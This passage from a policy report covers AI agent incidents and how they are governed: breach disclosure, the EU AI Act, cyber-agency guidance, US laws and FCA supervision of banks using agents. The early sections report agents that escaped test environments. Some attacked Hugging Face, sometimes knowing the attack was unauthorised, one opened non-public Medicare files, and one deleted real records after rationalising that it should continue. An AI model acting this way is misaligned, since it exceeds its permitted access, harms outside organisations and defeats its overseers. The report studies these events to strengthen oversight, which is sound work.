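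### Telling those affected

OpenAI's notice to Australia was slow to arrive and slow to reach the right people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from government emails and text messages:

- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
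- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that its portal had a vulnerability.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email, the news had reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A phone call to a senior security official would probably have saved several days. Organisations can also help by publishing an urgent contact and checking it at weekends.

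Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information than to wait.

Early accounts are often wrong, which is a reason to delay reporting. Anthropic's July post missed the fourth incident and didn't mention that one of the models had deleted records from a real organisation's systems, which Anthropic included in its September assessment. But the organisations Anthropic had contacted could begin securing their systems in July. They would have remained exposed for at least another six weeks if Anthropic had waited until it was sure of the details.

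The first notice of a breach can be short. The sender should identify the affected system, give the time of the breach, list what the agent is known to have accessed, and name someone who can answer questions. The sender can explain later why the agent exceeded its limits, and should mark anything uncertain as preliminary.

### Reconstructing what happened

OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face breach almost day by day from its agents' actions, messages and written reasoning. These records also pointed to a cause, because agents with apparently impossible tasks were much more likely to look for help outside their limits. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others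 refused to take part.

Repairs can destroy this kind of evidence. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected software in early July, it also cleared the agents' messages, though enough other records survived to date the first message to 12 May. A company should copy the evidence before starting repairs, unless the delay would let the agent do more harm.

Independent investigators can establish only what their terms allow. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the main attack but excludes the warnings in May and OpenAI's discovery of the breach. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wider access for investigating Anthropic's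 own incidents, including access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to staff who may share confidential information.

Anthropic's search shows how much the number of known breaches depends on where investigators look. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first review of about 141,000 had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

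Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. Its researchers later restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, at different points in its transcript and made it clearer that the target was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

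This test needed a full transcript and the original model. A company that deletes or replaces a model right after a breach may lose the chance to find out why it happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it, which prevents further use without destroying the model.

There is less public evidence about the Medicare breach, and outsiders know more about who received which email than about what was in the files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The Australian government reviewed its own arrangements after the breach but didn't release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

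Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its wider review was costing more than US$500,000 a day. A deployer with one purchasing agent has far less to search, but it still needs records that software can search quickly.

### Changing the limits

Both developers changed their controls as well as their instructions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which should help prevent a repeat of what happened in early July.

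Anthropic's new rules are easier for an ordinary deployer to copy. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is possible. Prompts must list the permitted targets and actions, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that access is impossible.

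If a purchasing agent's prompt says that the bank will reject payments above £5,000, but the bank has no such cap, the agent may take a successful £7,200 payment as proof that the payment was allowed. The instruction "Do not pay more than £5,000 without approval" applies whether or not the bank has a cap.

Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that these simulations may not predict behaviour on real systems. Even so, 30% is too high to rely on the model alone.

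### What companies must report

No general rule requires companies to report every breach of an agent's limits, but the EU's AI Act has a narrower duty to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

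The purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and an unauthorised £7,200 payment would be unlikely to count as a serious incident. The Medicare breach might not count either if, as OpenAI says, the agent saw no personal information.

Australia is considering a broader reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date, although The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) calls the safeguards mandatory. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, according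 to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to go further in one respect, by covering near misses as well as significant AI failures.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay that follows a company becoming aware of an incident. In the Medicare case, 55 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, and another 29 before it told the government. A 15-day limit would have cut the second period roughly in half but left the first unchanged. It could even reward companies for not looking for breaches. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep adequate records.

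### Near misses and the incentive to stay silent

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a payment to a fraudster that the bank happens to reject. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, makes a similar distinction in its public monitor of AI events, which labels each event an incident or a hazard. The monitor's entries include *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But a public monitor can't list near misses that companies keep secret.

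The best argument for reporting near misses is that they can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If a rule had required the team that noticed this to report it, someone with the power to stop the tests might have investigated.

Reports can also help other companies. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and found incidents that nobody knew about. OpenAI's report was about an actual breach, but an earlier warning that agents were escaping their test environments could have prompted the same search.

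The main problem is the number of reports. A payment gateway may block harmless mistakes every day, and automated monitors produce many false alarms. Anthropic's first scan flagged about 2% of 481 million transcripts, which led to only four known incidents. No regulator could read millions of such reports. Too many alerts can also cause a company to miss real problems. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

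Companies also have good reasons to stay silent. After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, it faced public criticism, a parliamentary inquiry and calls for legal action. If it had said nothing, the breach might never have become public. A near miss is even easier to hide, because there may be no victim to notice it.

Australia may offer some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would give companies less reason to hide breaches, but they should still have to repair the damage and stop running unsafe agents. The protection should not cover a company that reports only after somebody else has found the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. One likely reason is that their competitors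 would have to report too.

A workable rule would require a prompt report when an agent gets past a control, or when only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevents serious harm. Companies could count routine blocked attempts and submit the totals every few months. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access in May, but Example Components wouldn't have to report each time its gateway rejected a £7,200 payment.

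## What AI laws and government guidance require

Reporting rules help only after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act also sets out what companies must document and control beforehand, but its strictest rules cover few agents and don't apply until December 2027. Governments have also published guidance specifically on agents, which covers permissions in more detail but isn't binding.

### Whom the AI Act binds, and when

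The AI Act covers providers that sell AI systems in the EU and deployers based there. It also covers companies elsewhere if their systems' output is for use in the EU. If Example Components were a British company with a branch in Dublin, the Act could still cover it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

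High-risk systems put on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Deployers often change an agent's model or tools, so whether the rules cover an older agent will often depend on which changes count as significant.

A rule in Article 50 is already in force and covers many more agents. The provider of a system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the purchasing agent emails a salesperson, the salesperson should be able to tell that the sender is an AI system. The email doesn't have to disclose who the agent is acting for or the agent's £5,000 limit. The rule protects only people, so it doesn't apply when the agent deals with a supplier's software.

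### Which agents are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent is normally high-risk if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed under these fields. Buying workshop supplies isn't one of them. If Example Components also had an agent that read job applications, ranked the applicants and emailed the ones it rejected, that agent would be high-risk because recruitment is a listed use.

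The classification depends on what an agent is for, not on what it can access. The recruitment agent would be high-risk even if it could only read and rank CVs, whereas a purchasing agent with an unlimited bank credential is not. This makes some sense in a law meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, because a bad payment mostly hurts the company that made it. But it leaves out agents that do an ordinary job with far too much access, such as the OpenAI agent that opened non-public Medicare files while researching medical spending.

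The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, can add uses to the list. When doing so, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and whether its effects are reversible. It can add only uses within the eight fields, so covering purchasing agents would probably require new legislation.

Some systems used in these fields are exempt because they pose no significant risk. They include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. An agent that only converts CVs to a standard format might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

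In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Under the guidelines, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, the agent is still high-risk if a person approves its decisions, because human oversight doesn't change what the agent is for. If one agent read the CVs, a second scored them and a third wrote the shortlist, the authorities would assess all three as a single system.

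### When a general-purpose agent counts

Many companies build their agents on general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents such a product as suitable for a wide range of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. The product is then high-risk. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent screening job applicants.

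Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines stresses that a system can't be high-risk if its intended purpose matches no use in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* similarly argues that the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly. Its example is smart-home appliances, though, which have a more obvious purpose than a general-purpose agent does.

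The draft seems broad for general-purpose agents. A provider that never mentions recruitment could be treated as having built a high-risk recruitment system. The Commission has a good reason for this, since a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by selling a recruitment tool under a vague name. But the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its own materials, and not mentioning a use is weak evidence that the provider intends it.

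The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still settle which AI systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark until it does. A provider that wants to keep its system out of the high-risk category should therefore clearly exclude high-risk uses in everything it publishes, and its sales staff should say the same.

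Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company can become a provider under the law by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. If Example Components builds its recruitment agent on a general-purpose platform, it takes on the provider's duties, including writing technical documentation and formally assessing whether the agent complies. The platform's owner would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known faults, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, Example Components would have to document a system it can't fully inspect, so it should read the platform's terms before building.

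### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record, among other things, the time of each use and who checked the result.

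A recruitment agent's log could therefore record every rejection email but not who authorised the agent to send it. It is debatable whether such a log would satisfy Article 12, which also requires logs to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Technical standards being written by European standards bodies may eventually clarify this. A provider that follows the finished standards can presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Most were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

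Both the provider and the deployer must keep whatever logs they control for at least six months. If the recruitment agent sends its emails through another company's service, that company may hold the best evidence even though it is neither the provider nor the deployer. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the third year could therefore find that no record of the agent's actions remains, even though the provider still has full documentation of how it was supposed to work.

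Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect the logs. These instructions are the Act's closest equivalent to a disclosure of what an agent is authorised to do, but like a system card, they describe the product rather than the permissions a particular customer gives its agent.

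Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The Act doesn't define levels of autonomy or say what kind of oversight each one needs, so providers have to justify their own choice. For example, an agent that drafts rejections for a recruiter would need less oversight than one that sends 500 overnight.

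The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. The last requirement is probably the weakest, because Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a reminder about automation bias might not have made much difference.

Guda and colleagues conclude that an agent fails Article 14 if no person has the power to stop it, even if nobody attacks it. That seems right when Article 14 is read with Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning oversight to a junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to press the stop button would not be enough.

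### What deployers must do

Article 26 also requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. This can turn a declared limit into a legal duty. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, Example Components has to make sure that one does, and a sentence in the agent's prompt would not be enough. But the duty covers only limits in the provider's instructions. If the company's HR director decided that the agent may never reject internal candidates, Article 26 would not make that rule binding.

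The deployer has several other duties:

- It must monitor the agent. If following the instructions could still create a serious risk, it must suspend the agent and tell the provider and the authorities.
- It must inform employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.
- It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Job applicants would learn that an agent is involved, though not necessarily what it may decide alone.
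- It must cooperate with the authorities.

Article 27 adds a duty for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III, they generally have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, how people will oversee it and how someone can complain. They send the results to the authority and must update the assessment when it goes out of date. For a council's housing agent, the assessment would give the authority a fairly good description of the agent's work. Example Components, a private manufacturer, wouldn't have to write one for its recruitment agent.

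### Registration

The provider of most systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. Much of the database is public, and entries include the provider's details and the system's intended purpose. Except in areas such as law enforcement and migration, they also include the instructions for use, so a job applicant could read the instructions for a recruitment system. A provider that relies on the exemption for low-risk systems must document its reasons and register too, which makes it harder to claim the exemption unnoticed.

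Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one that is missing from the database. Private deployers don't have to register their use, so if 1,000 companies use the same recruitment product, the database could contain a single entry for it. An applicant could look up the product but not find out whether the company they applied to lets it reject people without a recruiter's approval.

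The database is therefore more like a catalogue of products than a register of agents. The Act doesn't provide for a list of every company's agents, which would be expensive to compile and keep current.

### Penalties for false claims and missing controls

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. They are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover:

| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
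|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a prohibited purpose | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking the main duties of providers or deployers | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million | 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for breaking a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. For large companies, it is whichever is higher. A small company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000, while a large one with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million.

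The middle row covers a control that doesn't work. If the provider's instructions require a recruiter's approval and Example Components has no effective way to ensure it, the company has broken Article 26. The last row covers a false answer. If an authority asks how the agent works and the company says a recruiter approves every rejection when nobody does, it has also given misleading information. A provider can also face a fine if it misclassifies its system as low-risk to avoid the rules.

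Authorities can also demand a provider's documentation and any logs it controls, and can make it correct the system or take it off the market. These powers may matter more than fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had already been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Developers of the largest models are therefore likely to face scrutiny well before most deployers do.

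None of these penalties would apply to a false entry for the purchasing agent. Example Components could tell suppliers that its agent has a £5,000 limit while leaving the bank credential uncapped, without breaking any of the high-risk rules. A supplier that lost money might have a claim under other laws, but the authority that enforces the AI Act would have little basis for acting.

### Advice from six cyber security agencies

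Agencies that advise companies on cyber security start from what an AI agent can access, which the AI Act's categories mostly leave out. CISA (2026) announced that it and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had published joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce.

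Its main example closely resembles the purchasing agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust whatever it sends them. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

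The agencies recommend several controls that would make this attack harder:

- Give each agent only the privileges its task needs, and check its identity and permissions centrally for every request.
- Issue short-lived credentials for high-impact actions.
- Stop agents from changing their own privileges.
- Require an expiry time and a record of the whole chain of grants whenever an agent delegates to another.
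- Keep agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

They also recommend a trusted registry of agents, which the company regularly compares with the agents it has running. The company should deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry. This is stronger than just keeping a list, because an agent set up without permission couldn't connect. Checking the registry still wouldn't catch an agent running under an employee's own login.

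The guidance illustrates the problem of accountability with several agents that together approve an incorrect payment. Each did only part of the work, and their logs are in different places, so nobody can tell which one caused the mistake. The agencies recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents, and policies that specify who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

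The agencies admit that complete logs can be huge and repetitive. They advise companies to store them efficiently without losing critical information, but don't explain how to tell in advance which information will be critical.

The guidance is also hard to follow as a whole, because the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks but also explain how to approve high-stakes actions by having several agents agree before a person decides. Taken literally, the low-risk limit would rule out the purchasing agent, since few people would call paying suppliers low-risk. Many companies will use agents for such work anyway, so the detailed controls are probably more useful than the limit. Requiring agents to agree is one of the weaker controls, because agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

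The guidance is general advice and carries no penalties. It recommends that the company keep records for its own use, but includes no recommendation to show them to suppliers or customers. Singapore's framework is also voluntary.

### Laws and promises in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a patchwork of state laws and industry-specific rules. One of the broader laws is the Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. Like the EU's Act, it divides duties between developers and deployers and focuses on areas such as employment, lending and healthcare. It could therefore apply to an AI agent used in recruitment, but probably not to one that buys drill bits.

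Several other measures focus on the companies that develop AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state, which can fine them for violations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's SB 813 provides for a register of auditors.

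These measures concern a developer's general safety practices. They could improve the models that agents run on, and independent audits improve on developers' own assurances. But none of the measures appears to require a deployer to state what its agent may do, or an auditor to check whether a particular company's purchasing agent can spend more than £5,000. An auditor could find a developer's safety procedures excellent even if one of the developer's customers runs an agent with a bank credential that has no spending limit.

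The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar focus. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no authority can enforce it in court. If a company publicly claimed to follow it and didn't, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive under existing law, which also applies to false claims about an agent's limits.

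In the US, the most detailed statement of an agent's authority is likely to be in a contract. Mayer Brown recommends that companies agree with their providers on an "authorized action profile" for each agent. The profile would list the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can use, the actions it may take alone, those that need approval and those it must never take. The contract can also require technical limits, such as a cap on transactions, and logs that are good enough to check whether the agent kept to its profile.

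This covers most of the purchasing agent's disclosure entry and, unlike the government guidance, gives the other party to the contract a legal right to insist on the disclosure. But a supplier or job applicant outside the contract may never see the profile, and a regulator wouldn't normally check it. A small company may also have to accept the provider's standard terms.

### The measures compared

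The measures below that deal most directly with an agent's permissions are voluntary. The binding ones mostly concern the product, its developer or the people it affects.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | What they must disclose, and to whom | What an authority can do about a false or unenforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Instructions to deployers; product details, usually including those instructions, in an EU database; notice to affected people; evidence to authorities | Demand evidence, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines, if the limit is part of a duty under the Act |
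| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, already in force | Providers of systems that deal directly with people | That the system is AI, to the people dealing with it | Fine a provider that hides the use of AI; the rule doesn't cover the agent's limits |
| Six-agency guidance | No | Organisations that build or use agents | Nothing to outsiders; it recommends an internal registry and logs | Nothing under the guidance |
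| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Nothing compulsory | Nothing under the framework |
| Colorado's Act | Yes | Developers and deployers of systems used in areas such as employment and lending | Information for deployers and affected people | Act on breaches of the law's own duties, which probably don't include a purchasing limit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety practices to the public; incidents to the state | Fine the developer, but not a deployer whose agent exceeds its limit |
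| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | AI developers | Evidence to independent auditors | No apparent power over a deployer's own limits |
| California's SB 813 | Provides for a register | Auditors of AI | Auditors' details, in the register | No apparent power over a deployer's own limits |
| White House accord | No | Six companies that signed it | Evidence to outside auditors, by promise only | Nothing under the accord; possible action against deceptive claims |

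## How financial regulators supervise firms that use agents

If a bank used an AI agent to make purchases, a regulator could already ask who answers for the agent and what stops it from overspending. A UK bank needs authorisation before it can offer regulated services, named senior managers answer for each part of its business, and regulators can demand its records. These rules apply to whatever a bank uses to serve its customers, including AI agents, although they weren't written for them. Finance is therefore the most developed case of supervising agents without a law specifically about them.

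The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would rely on two existing sets of rules to supervise firms that use agents: the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty.

### Senior managers and the Consumer Duty

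Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Suppose a bank has an agent that moves customers' spare money into savings accounts. The agent may move up to £500 a month for each customer and must leave at least £200 in the current account. If a fault lets it move £5,000, the FCA could ask the head of retail banking whether anyone had tested the limit, who was watching the agent and how quickly they could stop it. The head couldn't simply blame the software supplier. According to the payments news site The Paypers, the FCA's position is that the firm and its senior managers are responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it.

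A manager who had the limit tested and acted on the results may have taken reasonable steps even if the agent later fails, but one who never asked what the agent could do will struggle to show that they took any. The regime therefore gives managers a personal reason to keep register entries, test results and accountability records, which they may need as evidence.

The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The duty can cover harm that a check on permissions would miss. If the savings agent moves £500 the day before a customer's rent is due and leaves £200 in the account, it has kept to both limits, but the rent payment fails. The bank could have foreseen this because the same payment goes out every month.

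An agent can also exceed its authority without harming a customer, for example by opening staff payroll files. The Consumer Duty is of little use in such cases, so a supervisor would have to rely on other rules, such as those on a firm's internal controls.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives firms examples to learn from, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test new systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and stresses that they are illustrative and create no new requirements. The FCA had promised the examples in March, after a recommendation from Parliament's Treasury Committee.

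The examples cover AI in general, but several of the failures would be worse with an agent. According to the National Law Review, some firms launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise the problem or challenge a decision. If the tool drafts letters, somebody can hold them back while the firm resolves the problem, but an agent that moves money may continue until someone works out who can stop it.

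Other firms accepted a supplier's assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Giving an agent a new model or tool could suddenly change what the firm needs to monitor.

Among the better examples, one firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch. Another designed its service so it could switch between AI providers. The FCA also found that firms using AI responsibly tend to define in advance when a system must pass a problem to a person.

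These case studies are a good guide to what supervisors will ask, but they don't show how common each practice is, and copying one doesn't prove that a firm complies with the rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map where they use AI and to be ready to explain who oversees it day to day and who is ultimately accountable. For agents, the simplest way to do this is to keep a central register that lists each agent's owner, sponsor, access and controls.

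### Questions a supervisor can ask

The toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, gives supervisors a shared vocabulary that includes four degrees of human involvement. These are useful because a supervisor can check a firm's claim that "a human is in the loop". If a bank says that staff approve every savings transfer above £300, the supervisor can ask for last month's transfers above that amount, the approval for each, and the time between request and approval. It can also ask what happened when the approver was away.

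The methods banks use to check what their staff can access work less well for agents. In a typical access review, a manager looks at a list every few months and confirms that each person still needs their permissions. This works fairly well for a cashier, whose job rarely changes. But an agent might get a new tool the day after a review, or hold a permission for only ten minutes between reviews. The manager may also overlook two permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

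Reviews can still find excess permissions, as they did at the consumer lender described by Guda and colleagues. But a bank would do better to repeat these reviews whenever an agent's tools, model or task changes, and to show the supervisor which permissions the agent used.

### When a customer's agent contacts the bank

Banks must also deal with agents their customers use. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, a firm should be able to tell when a customer is using an agent, check what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and help the customer if something goes wrong.

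For a customer whose agent asks the bank to move £3,000 to an account elsewhere, a bank might approach the four questions like this:

| Question | Useful evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | A signed request, or a separate login for the agent | An agent using the customer's own password looks like the customer |
| Has the customer consented? | A consent the customer gave while logged in to the bank, with an expiry date | The customer may have misunderstood what they agreed to |
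| What may the agent do? | Limits on accounts, amounts and payees that the bank's software can check | A fraudster may trick the agent into a payment within its limits |
| Who helps if something goes wrong? | A contact at the bank who can suspend the agent's access | The bank and the agent's provider may each refer the customer to the other |

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. A customer who agrees that an agent can read her balance and compare savings rates has not agreed that it can move her savings. The UK's open banking system already separates these permissions. One kind of authorised company can read account information with the customer's consent, and another can start payments. With variable recurring payments, the customer agrees to limits on amounts and the bank checks each payment against them. An agent that works through this system would give the bank far better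 evidence of its authority than one that logs in as the customer.

If Example Components' bank asked the same questions about what the purchasing agent may do, it could put the £5,000 limit on the credential.

The FCA also tells firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they might take on. Refusing can also be risky, because customers who want to use agents may share their passwords with the agents, and the bank then cannot tell which payments came from an agent. With a wallet, the bank can limit how much goes in but may not see what the agent buys afterwards.

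### When an agent's provider needs authorisation

Whether financial regulation applies to a company depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

An agent that explains how savings accounts work might not need authorisation, but one that arranges a loan for its user might. The FCA notes that some products could come within its rules as they evolve. A software update that gives an agent a payment tool could therefore bring its provider within those rules. Providers should check the legal position at launch and before each such update. The FCA plans to keep assessing these services as they change and to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms,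 policymakers and technology providers.

### A framework for identity and delegated authority

If each bank answered the questions about customers' agents in its own way, an agent that deals with ten banks would need ten kinds of proof. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) announced that the FCA would work on a common framework with industry, other regulators and the leading AI developers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists the framework's four subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

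These topics still need rules. The framework will have to specify who issues an agent's credentials, whether a credential must include spending limits, and how quickly a bank learns that a customer has withdrawn consent. It will also need to work with other countries' standards, since a UK bank's customers will use agents built by American companies.

The FCA also wants assurance of agents to be "continuous" and "conditional". This probably means, as in Zabolotnii's proposal, that a firm's approval of an agent should last only as long as the conditions it was based on still hold. The planned reporting of near misses will come under the FCA's existing rules on major incidents.

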